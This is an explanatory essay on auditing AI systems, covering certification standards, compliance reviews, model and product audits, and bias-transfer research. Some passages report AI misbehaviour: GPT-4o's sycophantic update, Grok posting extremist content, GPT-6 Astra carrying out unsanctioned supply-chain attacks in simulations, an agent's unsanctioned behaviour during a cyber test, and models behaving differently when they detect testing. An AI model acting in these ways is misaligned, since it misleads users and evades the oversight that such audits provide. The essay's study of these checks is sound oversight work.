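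European officials have a different objection. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Union's in-house science service, argues that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A toymaker, for example, might carefully manage the risk that a scandal will reduce sales without estimating how likely its toy is to injure a child. The brief concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 is "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, though it contains some useful clauses. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this mismatch as the reason for requesting a new standard on quality management. Both documents are about the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, and the Act has separate obligations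 for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o.

### Rules for the certifiers

A certificate is also only as reliable as the firm that issues it. Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune. She runs the firm that certified Anthropic, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

ISO responded with ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced its certificate. The standard adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies. In the final draft, dated January 2025, ISO barred certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on how to manage AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also barred them from carrying out those clients' internal audits, even under another name. The draft requires the audit team to understand AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of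 business, and ISO acknowledges in it that one person may not know all of this.

These rules conflict with the collaborative auditing that Mökander and colleagues want. Under the draft, a certifier may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution, though a developer can hire someone else to help with its design. ISO has chosen independence over collaboration, which makes sense because the certifier must judge the same company again later.

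The draft's rules on audit time are less reassuring. One of the main inputs is the number of people who work on the client's AI systems, with adjustments for other factors. Headcount alone would be a poor guide to how much there is to check, because a fairly small team can train a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

### Checking a developer against its own promises

Homewood and colleagues propose a check more closely tied to the dangers of advanced AI, the third-party compliance review, in which outsiders assess whether a company is keeping to its safety framework. These frameworks set out how developers will keep catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to compliance reviews when the paper appeared. Demand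 for outside reviewers of all kinds may grow, since six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

A compliance review does not cover adequacy, meaning whether the framework would keep people safe if the company followed it. A company that promised very little could therefore pass easily. The separation between compliance and adequacy is deliberate, and adequacy is left to other work, but members of the public who hear that a company has "passed a safety review" may not know the difference.

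Before reviewers can check a promise, they often have to turn it into something they can observe. Suppose a company has promised that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, will stay accurate after the release. Homewood and colleagues break this down into five controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. The company should have:

- two named people who monitor the safety case
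- a protocol for escalating incidents to an engineer on call
- a system for sorting user feedback
- a review of possible threats every quarter
- a meeting about the safety case after each release

The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. This is much easier than judging the promise directly, and it shows the company what to fix. But a company could have all five controls and still have an inaccurate safety case, for instance if both monitors lacked the expertise to spot an error. Alternatively, the reviewer can grade each process's maturity from one to five, which captures more but takes more work to set up.

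Some promises are too vague to check by either method. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework, from 2023, as "speculative". Anthropic wrote in its own framework that it "may" ask outside experts for their views before a final decision, so it would keep that promise whether or not it asked them. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with conditions, such as a given test result, under which the company must consult someone. They also want reviewers to list the promises they could not assess.

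No existing type of firm is well suited to governance audits. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets, but they know little about the most advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. One proposal is therefore to combine the two types of firm. Whoever does the review will have a reason to be lenient, because auditors want to keep large clients and small firms may depend on a single one.

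The paper describes three versions of the review, the weakest of which would give the public almost no assurance. In that version, a Big Four firm would read charts, minutes and public statements and grade the company's promises as written. The company could go ahead with its plans whatever the result, and would announce only that a review had taken place, even if it had failed. In the most demanding version, reviewers would use all four kinds of evidence every 12 months, the public would see a summary, and the company would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

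### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update for flattering users is a good test of what governance audits can do, because OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of its own review process. The update was a routine one. GPT-4o had already had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each of them, staff tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. OpenAI put the April candidate through several kinds of check:

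| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also replies about suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's values | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
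| Sycophancy evaluation | Flattery and excessive agreement | No such test in the release process |

The experts' warning was vaguer than it looks in hindsight. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's decision-makers gave more weight to satisfied users, and the company later called this the wrong decision.

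The missing sycophancy test is harder to excuse. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025). Staff had also been discussing this risk in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work had yet become part of the release process.

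### What a governance audit could have caught

An auditor who compared the Model Spec with the list of release tests would have had a good chance of noticing that OpenAI had written down a goal but had no test for it. The auditor would probably have found other untested goals too, because OpenAI said it was still working on areas its tests did not cover. Interviews could have helped show which gap mattered most, since staff were already talking about the first one.

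The auditor might also have seen that the A/B test was a weak check on this update, because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI had just added to its training scores. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their clicks will make a model more flattering, and the model will then do better on a test that counts such clicks. An auditor could have worked this out from documents, but only with access to the training objectives.

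An auditor mapping responsibilities would have asked who could stop a release because a model's personality seemed wrong. OpenAI could block a launch over its main safety tests, but it admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour was less robust and less formal. Expert testers could report doubts, but OpenAI had no firm rule for what to do when these conflicted with good metrics.

The narrower checks would probably have missed all of this. Safety frameworks typically deal with catastrophic risks, so a company could fully comply with one and still release a model that flatters people. A certifier who asked whether OpenAI tested its models before release would have found that it ran many tests.

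A governance auditor could also check afterwards whether OpenAI kept its promises. OpenAI promised to approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch, and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, after releasing this one with no proactive announcement and little detail in the release notes. An auditor could pick several later launches and ask to see who approved the behaviour, on what evidence, and what OpenAI told its users.

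But even an excellent governance audit would not have shown that the April model was sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes had together weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check. Finding that combined effect required testing the model itself, because an auditor could not have predicted it from the plans. An auditor who visits once a year also cannot examine every release of a model that changes every few months.

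Other facts came to light only once people were using ChatGPT. OpenAI said that people were asking it for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. OpenAI also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the effects of sycophancy worse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare tendency to encourage impulsive decisions could have affected many of them. An auditor would have needed evidence from the users themselves to learn how many acted on that encouragement.

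## Model audits: testing a model before its uses are known

A model audit might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before launch. The developer can use an audit's results to retrain the model, and downstream developers who receive the report can design around the model's weaknesses.

Model audits are difficult because a model's faults matter more in some jobs than in others. If one answer in ten contains an invented detail, the model might still tell a child excellent stories, but a lawyer could not rely on it. The auditor has to decide what to test without knowing who will use the model or what for. Mökander and colleagues consider this difficult but possible. They suggest either examining features the model has whatever its use, or testing it on many possible uses and combining the results.

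### Examining the training data

An auditor can check whether a training dataset is complete and consistent without having a particular product in mind. If nearly all the text is in English, for example, users in any industry should expect worse results in other languages. Mökander and colleagues doubt that anyone can assemble an entirely unbiased dataset, but they think a record of how the developer assembled a dataset can help others anticipate its biases.

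These checks take a lot of resources for large datasets, and the results are hard to interpret because more racist text in the data does not always lead to a more racist model. Biased data can help a model to recognise bias, and training on human feedback can then steer the model away from it. So an auditor who finds a lot of racist text knows what to test for, but still has to run the tests.

### Combining scores from many uses

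Mökander and colleagues think that trying out many uses of a model may be a better way to judge its performance. The auditor tests the model on a range of tasks, gives each task a weight and adds up the weighted scores. Suppose model A scores 90 on translation and 60 on legal advice, while model B scores 75 on both. The models tie if the two tasks have equal weight, and model A scores higher overall if translation has more.

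| Weight on translation | Weight on legal advice | Model A's total | Model B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 84 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 66 | 75 |

If *w* is the weight on translation, model A's total is

90*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 30*w*

and model B's total is always 75. Model A therefore wins whenever translation gets more than half the weight.

The models are the same in every row, and only the imagined customer changes. A weight of 0.8 on translation might suit a travel company, and a weight of 0.2 might suit a law firm with a few foreign clients. Choosing weights therefore means assuming a use, which the auditor was trying to avoid. Even choosing equal weights means assuming a customer who does both jobs equally often and loses as much from a mistake in either. Leaving out a task, such as talking to five-year-olds, gives it a weight of zero.

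Adding the scores also gives a point on each test the same value, though the legal test may have harder questions. And an average can hide a serious weakness. An auditor who judged each model by its worst result would prefer model B, by 75 to 60, whatever the weights.

A simple remedy is to publish the separate scores and let customers apply their own weights. The auditor still has to choose the tasks, and Mökander and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 chapter that this remains difficult.

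### Criteria and properties

To narrow the choice, the 2023 proposal sets three criteria for the properties that auditors should test:

- A property should be socially and ethically relevant, which means that it connects directly to a known risk.
- It should be predictably transferable, so that what auditors find in the model also affects the products built on it.
- It should be meaningfully operationalisable, which means that auditors have the tools and methods to measure it.

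Unjust discrimination, which depends on the job and the jurisdiction, meets the first criterion but does poorly on the third. Mökander and colleagues give four examples of properties that they think do better, and auditors can change the list.

| Property | What the auditor wants to know | Tests named in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well the model does on various tasks | GLUE, SuperGLUE, BIG-bench |
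| Robustness | How it copes with unexpected or hostile prompts | AdvGLUE, ANLI |
| Information security | How hard it is to extract the training data | "Exposure", a measure of whether the model has memorised rare passages |
| Truthfulness | How often it produces falsehoods, and how bad the worst ones are | TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions |

The tests in the right-hand column are now mostly of historical interest. GLUE, for example, combines results on several language tasks into one score. Critics were already complaining in 2023 that models soon matched non-expert humans on such benchmarks, which made it hard to compare one model with another. BIG-bench included tasks that seemed too difficult for the models of the time.

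The properties are less dated than the tests, although the 2024 chapter drops truthfulness from its examples. An auditor can't always demand a perfect score. In information security, for example, training techniques that reduce how much a model memorises generally make it less accurate and slower to train.

### What outside evaluators test in 2026

Much outside testing now concerns whether a model could help someone do serious harm. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

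One of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests consists of 95 exercises at four levels of difficulty. The harder ones, which the institute built with two security firms, include exploiting memory flaws and unpacking disguised malware. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99 per cent of the exercises at practitioner level and 71.4 per cent at expert level. The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a complete attack without human help. The ranges the institute described in 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success did not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

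Evaluators have trouble keeping their tests hard enough. In February 2026 the institute estimated the length of the cyber tasks, measured by how long they take human experts, that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability. It found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat the trend, and their scores of nearly 100 per cent began to exceed the limits of the tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A near-perfect score shows only that a model's ability is at least as high as the test can measure.

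The AI Security Institute also looks at what models do without permission. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on. Testing such models can be risky. The institute has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own cyber tests, and in October it described changes to the security of its evaluations.

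Tests of dangerous abilities depend less on knowing a model's uses than a weighted average does, because they assume one kind of user, an attacker, who may not need a product built on the model. A positive result also applies fairly well to later uses. If a model can plan a break-in during a test, anyone who builds on that model has to account for the ability. A negative result is less informative, because somebody may later find a better prompt or give the model better tools.

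These tests are less useful to a toymaker, who mainly wants to know how the model will talk to children. The UK government (2025) also stressed that the institute runs controlled tests and does not measure real-world use.

### Does bias survive fine-tuning?

A model audit is much less useful if its findings do not carry over to products. Researchers have tested this directly for social bias, beginning with word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a point in a mathematical space, where words with similar uses lie close together. In a biased embedding, male words might lie closer to words about careers and female words closer to words about family. The most common measure of this is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It starts with the association of a single word:

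association = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

The tester adds up the associations for a list of male words, does the same for a list of female words, and takes the difference between the totals as the bias.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) checked whether WEAT scores predict bias in working systems. They trained embeddings on English and Spanish text with two common methods, word2vec and fastText. They used these in systems that detect hate speech and, in English only, in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. To get a wide range of scores, they made the embeddings more or less biased by removing up to 5 per cent of the training text or by changing words' positions in the embedding after training. They measured whether each finished system worked less well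 for some groups.

A comparison of hundreds of models found no reliable correlation between an embedding's WEAT score and the bias of the finished system. For pronouns, the two rose together moderately with word2vec embeddings, but not with fastText. In some of the hate speech experiments, lower WEAT scores went with more bias. The embedding method also mattered in unexpected ways. Before any adjustment, the English hate speech detectors based on fastText were 10 points more precise for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women, while those based on word2vec were 4 points less precise.

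Such embeddings are much simpler than language models. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, therefore studied RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned one copy to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and another to spot toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly the model linked each occupation with "he" or "she". Afterwards, they calculated a ratio for each occupation:

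bias ratio = share of "she" biographies classified correctly ÷ share of "he" biographies classified correctly

They then altered the model before fine-tuning it, by adding random noise to its embeddings, applying a bias-removing algorithm at various strengths, or skipping pre-training altogether. If the bias in the product came from the model, these changes should have had a large effect. But at every strength of the algorithm, surgeons whose biographies used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those whose biographies used "she". Even the copy with no pre-training had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. In the toxicity task, noise or a lack of pre-training modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay", did not shrink.

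The data used for fine-tuning explained most of the bias. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10 per cent higher, the bias ratio was 6.5 per cent higher. A large change in the model's own bias, as big as the one the algorithm produced for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent in the ratio. Yet the researchers could not fix the problem by evening out the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, which hardly changed the pre-trained model's results.

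An auditor does not need to know the cause of a bias, as long as the measurement predicts it. Before any intervention, the bias in RoBERTa correlated with the bias in the finished classifiers, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for the toxicity task. The model's score therefore accounts for about 18 and 35 per cent of the variation in the classifiers' bias (the squares of the correlations). That is enough to justify warning customers, but a recruitment firm would still have to test its own product.

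Reducing bias in a model can also reduce bias in products built on it, even though the model's bias score is a poor guide to the product's bias. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) describes training a language model to reduce its bias, then fine-tuning it for a new task without further precautions. The earlier training could still make the finished classifier less biased.

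### Does bias survive prompting?

Many downstream developers now adapt a model by writing a system prompt, without changing its weights. More of the model's bias may therefore survive in their products, and Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found evidence that it does in *Bias after Prompting*. They gave four models 3,160 sentences, each with two workers and a pronoun, such as a sentence about a nurse and a farmer in which "she" was screaming. For 40 occupations, they compared how often a model matched the pronoun to that worker when it was "he" and when it was "she". They measured this first by looking at how the model would continue the text, and then with multiple-choice prompts, with or without worked examples.

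The biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlations for other traits varied more, from at least 0.98 for age down to 0.42 for nationality.

A high correlation shows that the same occupations are biased in the same direction, but the size of the bias can change a lot. In the largest Llama model, the average bias fell from 22 per cent to 10 per cent with a simple prompt, while in Falcon it barely changed, from 29 per cent to 28 per cent. The two measurements used the same sentences, so they were more alike than a laboratory test and a real product would be.

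The wording of a downstream developer's prompt can matter too. The researchers put reversed stereotypes, such as "all flutists are men", before every question. The smaller Llama model's pattern of bias flipped, with a correlation of −0.62, while Falcon's stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.87. A toymaker who copied a bias-reducing prompt from another company could not assume it would work on a different model.

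*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) used tasks closer to those of real products. The researchers gave seven models three standard tests of gender bias, then asked the models to write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers and exercises for people learning English. Each story was about a child who grows up to have one of 40 occupations. The researchers generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task and counted the pronouns to see whether the models followed gender stereotypes, such as making plumbers male and nurses female.

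Three of the models were Llama 2 chatbots of different sizes, and the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three standard tests. The researchers then compared the three chatbots on three writing tasks, using three measures of bias for each. The middle-sized model was the least biased in only two of these nine comparisons, while picking a model at random each time would have identified the least biased one three times on average. The results also differed between writing tasks, so a toymaker could not have used even a good test of English exercises to choose a model for bedtime stories.

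This result is compatible with the high correlations in *Bias after Prompting*. Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within a single model, while Lum and colleagues compared models with each other. A model can associate nurses with women in every setting, even if which of three models does so least depends on the task. A toymaker choosing a model needs to compare models, and that comparison did not carry over between tasks. The evidence is limited because Lum and colleagues studied only gender and occupation and wrote the prompts themselves.

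On this evidence, Mökander and colleagues were right to leave most judgements about discrimination to application audits. They also recommended that model auditors use SEAT, an extension of WEAT to whole sentences, but nobody should assume that a SEAT score meets their own criterion of predictable transfer until someone has shown that it does for the model and method of adaptation in question.

### Does the test measure the right thing?

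A bias score could also mislead if the test does not measure bias well. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, and Mökander and colleagues identify it as a central limitation of model audits. A model could do well on TruthfulQA's general questions and still give false answers about children's medicines. In their 2024 chapter, they question what a robustness score of 7 out of 10 would mean. Companies may also train their models to do well on a popular test, which makes the test less informative. The 2023 paper argues that auditors can use imperfect measures while they work on better ones, just as courts settle disputes about truth every day without waiting for philosophers to agree on what truth is.

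For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers assess 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. The reviewers found weaknesses in almost all of them. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as often happens with ideas like "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Reusing exam questions causes particular problems. For example, examiners who ban calculators in a maths exam choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it would handle awkward numbers.

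Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters because short tests are noisy. If a model gets about half of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(0.25 ÷ *n*)

With 200 questions, the standard error of a model's score is about 3.5 percentage points. For the gap between two models with independent results, it is about 5 points, so one model could easily lead by 5 points through luck alone.

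The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers benchmarks published up to 2024, but not the private tests that government evaluators use.

Researchers sometimes check a benchmark by editing its questions. Rewording a question should leave the score alone, while changing what it asks may be expected to change the answer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, show that these checks can go wrong without anyone noticing. They examined their own work on two small models and five safety benchmarks, and found several errors that had produced plausible numbers:

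- A model scored 0.99 on a test of stereotyping, which looked like near-perfect fairness. The software had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the score showed the opposite.
- The software that read one model's answers could interpret only 44 per cent of them, and it counted the rest as wrong.
- Some edits to the questions never reached the model, so its answers looked perfectly stable.
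- One benchmark listed its correct answers first, and a model got a perfect score that may have reflected nothing more than a preference for early options.

Another problem was interpreting the results. On a bias test with three possible answers, one model gave the same answers when the researchers swapped the groups mentioned in the questions. It got only 34 per cent right, about what random guessing would achieve, so the unchanged answers may mean that it didn't understand the questions rather than that it was fair.

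Li and colleagues introduced one of their errors while fixing another, and they recommend that auditors publish a history of every fault they find. Their study is too small to show how common such errors are. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark earned a "confirmatory" verdict, but this result is not evidence about the benchmarks, because the researchers had not yet fully implemented two of the six checks that the verdict required.

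Even a well-designed test has a further weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### When to audit the model

Mökander and colleagues propose auditing models "after pre-training but prior to their release", and they favoured some benchmarks because researchers had developed them mainly for pre-trained models. This timing fits poorly now that post-training shapes so much of a model's behaviour and few customers use a model straight from pre-training.

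Post-training can change one audit result and leave another almost the same. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar and colleagues tested the Falcon model before and after instruction tuning, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. On sentences that went against a stereotype, Falcon's accuracy in matching pronouns to people rose from 61 to 78 per cent. Its average bias hardly changed, falling from 31 to 29 per cent. An auditor who tested only the earlier version would have been about right on the tuned model's bias but would have put its accuracy far too low, and could not have known in advance which result would last.

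A model audit could take place at any time between the end of pre-training and the launch, so a developer could submit an early version and then go on training it. The audit should cover the exact version that the developer plans to release, and the report should identify that version. Auditors may still want to test earlier versions, while faults are easier to fix.

### Grok in May and July 2025

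A chatbot's behaviour can also change sharply while its model stays the same. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that ran before the bot replied, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The company said outdated code had made Grok susceptible for 16 hours to the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. The instructions involved told the bot to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct.

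If xAI's explanations are right, a model audit completed the day before either incident would still have described the model accurately, but it would have been a poor guide to what Grok was about to post. The model may still have mattered, because a different one might have resisted the same instructions. Auditors could test for this by giving a model careless and malicious system prompts and recording how often it follows them. They could check xAI's account by running the same model with and without the changes. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident, but an auditor would also need the surrounding code and the exact version of the model running at the time.

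## Application audits: examining the product and its effects

An application audit examines a finished product, such as a toy or a hiring tool. It covers the prompt and the code around the model as well as the model. Grok's behaviour in 2025, for example, depended on its prompt and this code. Mökander and colleagues divide the work into a functionality audit, which checks the product's purpose, and an impact audit, which examines its effects on users, other groups and the natural environment.

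### Checking the purpose

A functionality auditor first asks whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, judging it against the laws and rules that apply to the industry and any voluntary principles or codes of conduct. Software for writing fake customer reviews would fail even if it wrote them well, and Mökander and colleagues would keep such a product off the market without testing it further.

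The auditor then asks whether the purpose fits the model. To judge this, the auditor needs a list of the uses the model's developer allows and forbids, which should be available from a governance audit, and a record of the model's weaknesses from a model audit. An auditor of Kumma would have compared the toy with OpenAI's usage policies and asked what FoloToy had done about each weakness it knew of. The check is also meant to catch exaggeration, such as a firm selling a "digital pharmacist" built on a model known to get doses wrong. If the developer has published neither document, the auditor has little to compare the product with.

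A company writes its own statement of purpose, which limits what this audit can find. "A friendly companion" sounds more innocent than "a source of advice for anxious teenagers", but both could describe the same chatbot. Users can also ignore the stated purpose. An impact auditor therefore examines only the product's effects on people, regardless of its purpose or design.

### Looking for effects

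Before release, an impact auditor can test the product in a sandbox, a controlled setting that imitates the real one. If the real setting is too unpredictable to imitate, the auditor has to reason from plausible scenarios. After release, the auditor can review samples of the product's output, use software to monitor it for unacceptable replies, and interview users. Mökander and colleagues say the company must redesign or withdraw the product if its effects are unacceptable.

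They assign discrimination to application audits because it depends on the setting. A toy that tells stories in which every nurse is a woman may reinforce a stereotype, but a hiring tool with the same bias could keep a man from getting a job. Whether a word is offensive also depends on the setting. People may use a word about themselves that would be insulting from a customer service bot, and a developer who removes the word from the model entirely may suppress writing by the group the developer was trying to protect.

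Over-reliance, or trusting a system more than is warranted, depends on the user. A tired parent with a feverish child may not check a confident but wrong answer about a dose, whereas a pharmacist probably would.

It can be hard to show that a product caused an effect. Suppose children who own talking bears sleep worse than other children. The bears may keep them awake, or parents of poor sleepers may be more likely to buy them. An auditor could find out by giving bears to a randomly chosen half of a group of families and comparing how the children in each half sleep.

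Randomisation is less useful when a product affects people who do not use it. In their 2024 chapter, Mökander and colleagues give the example of Facebook, whose recommendation algorithms researchers have long struggled to link to political polarisation. People who stay off Facebook still talk to and vote alongside people who use it, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. Mökander and colleagues suggest that legislators may have to decide case by case which indirect effects count.

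### A randomised study of medical advice

Andrew Bean, the lead author of *Measuring what Matters*, also co-wrote *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), which tested chatbots as medical advisers in an experiment with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

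| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models contained the medical knowledge, but participants often left out important details and did not always recognise the right suggestion when a model made it.

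A model auditor who reported the 94.9 per cent would have described the models accurately but greatly overstated how well a public helpline built on them would work. A standard adjustment could not have corrected this, because the drop was more than 60 percentage points for identifying conditions and only about 12 for choosing courses of action. The researchers also tried simulated patients, with a language model playing the user, but these did not predict how real people would fail. This is a problem for product testers, who often use simulated users because they are cheap.

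The control group matters as much as the scores, because it shows whether 34.5 per cent is better or worse than people manage without a chatbot.

The participants responded to written scenarios rather than their own symptoms, and the models date from 2024. A newer model might ask better questions and close some of the gap. Researchers would have to test it with people to find out, because a higher score for the model alone would not show whether the gap had narrowed.

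### Singapore's pilot

Few products get a randomised trial. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, is a more typical example of product testing. AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's infocomm regulator, brought together 17 organisations with AI products and 16 specialist testing firms, according to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Every product had to be in use or intended for use, and the testers had to come from outside the company that built or ran the product.

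| Organisation | Product | Tester | Examples of what they looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport | Visitor chatbot | Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Invented answers, toxic content, needless refusals |
| Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports | Softserve | Wrong facts or wrong advice on follow-up |
| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Fairly | Different selection rates by sex and race |
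| Standard Chartered | Draft emails to wealth management clients | PwC | Invented or contradictory claims |
| Fourtitude | Customer service chatbot | AIDX | Content that offends religious, cultural or racial sensitivities in Malaysia |
| Checkmate | Scam and fact checker | Advai | Attacks that make it label scams as genuine |

The testers' most common problem was finding suitable test data, a major challenge in 13 of the 17 cases. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except for general risks such as toxic content, because no public benchmark covers what a particular bank's staff ask about its internal documents. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but people had to annotate them again before software could use them for tests. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing in five cases, and in three the product's answers to the same question varied too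 much for consistent results.

Deciding what counts as a good answer was also difficult. One standard way to score a summary is to check how many of the source's main claims it includes, giving each claim equal weight. A summary of a colonoscopy report could score well and still leave out the number of polyps, which might make it useless to the doctor. A medical expert would spot the problem, but several testers had trouble getting enough time with experts.

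The pilot also gives reason to doubt that application auditors need little access. An auditor who can only query a product may find bad advice, as PIRG did with Kumma, but often cannot tell why the product gave it. At Changi General Hospital, Softserve compared the facts the model had extracted from each report with an expert-approved list. It then ran those facts through the decision tree behind the medical guidelines to see what the recommendation should have been. These two extra tests showed the hospital whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guidelines. In four of the pilot's cases, testers complained that they could not follow what happened inside the product.

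### How many tests are enough?

Most testers ran a few hundred tests, and many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total. If a product fails on a share *p* of conversations, and a tester tries *n* conversations picked at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A tester who runs 300 tests has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100 conversations. The chance falls to 26 per cent for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, and to 3 per cent for one that occurs once in 10,000. A chatbot with 50,000 conversations a day would produce the rarest of these faults about five times a day.

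In a guest article in the pilot's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time with 99.99 per cent confidence. If each random prompt independently has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing the failure, 10,000 prompts would give only a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and 99.99 per cent confidence would take about 92,000. Testers can do better by concentrating on situations where they expect trouble, as Guardrails AI did for Changi Airport with invented travellers and unusual requests. But they may not think of the situation that causes the failure, which is a strong reason to keep monitoring after release.

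### What the public learned

The pilot's organisers did not ask for the test results because they wanted to learn how to test products. Companies may have been more willing to take part on those terms. But a patient or a job applicant cannot learn from the report whether any of the 17 products was safe. Mökander and colleagues want companies to publish the results of application audits, at least in summary, so that customers can compare products and firms have a reason to fix faults.

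The organisations whose products were tested also decided which risks mattered most. A bank is likely to worry about breaking financial regulations and may care less about a customer who gives up on a confusing chatbot. The pilot was a good trial of technical testing, but it covered only part of an impact audit because it mainly tested the products' outputs, not what happened to people afterwards.

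A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 products from 14 sectors, as AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports. One of them, MangaChat, is a chatbot that gives early emotional support to children and young people, so it is more like Kumma than any product in the first pilot was.

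### From a test result to a verdict

Once a test has produced a result, somebody has to decide how serious it is. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) explain how their audit firm, Eticas, does this, with published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4 as the example. The testers put people's email addresses into the conversation and then tried to make the model reveal them. It never did when they simply asked, but it revealed the addresses in 51 per cent of trials after they showed it one example of such a disclosure, and in 84 per cent after three examples.

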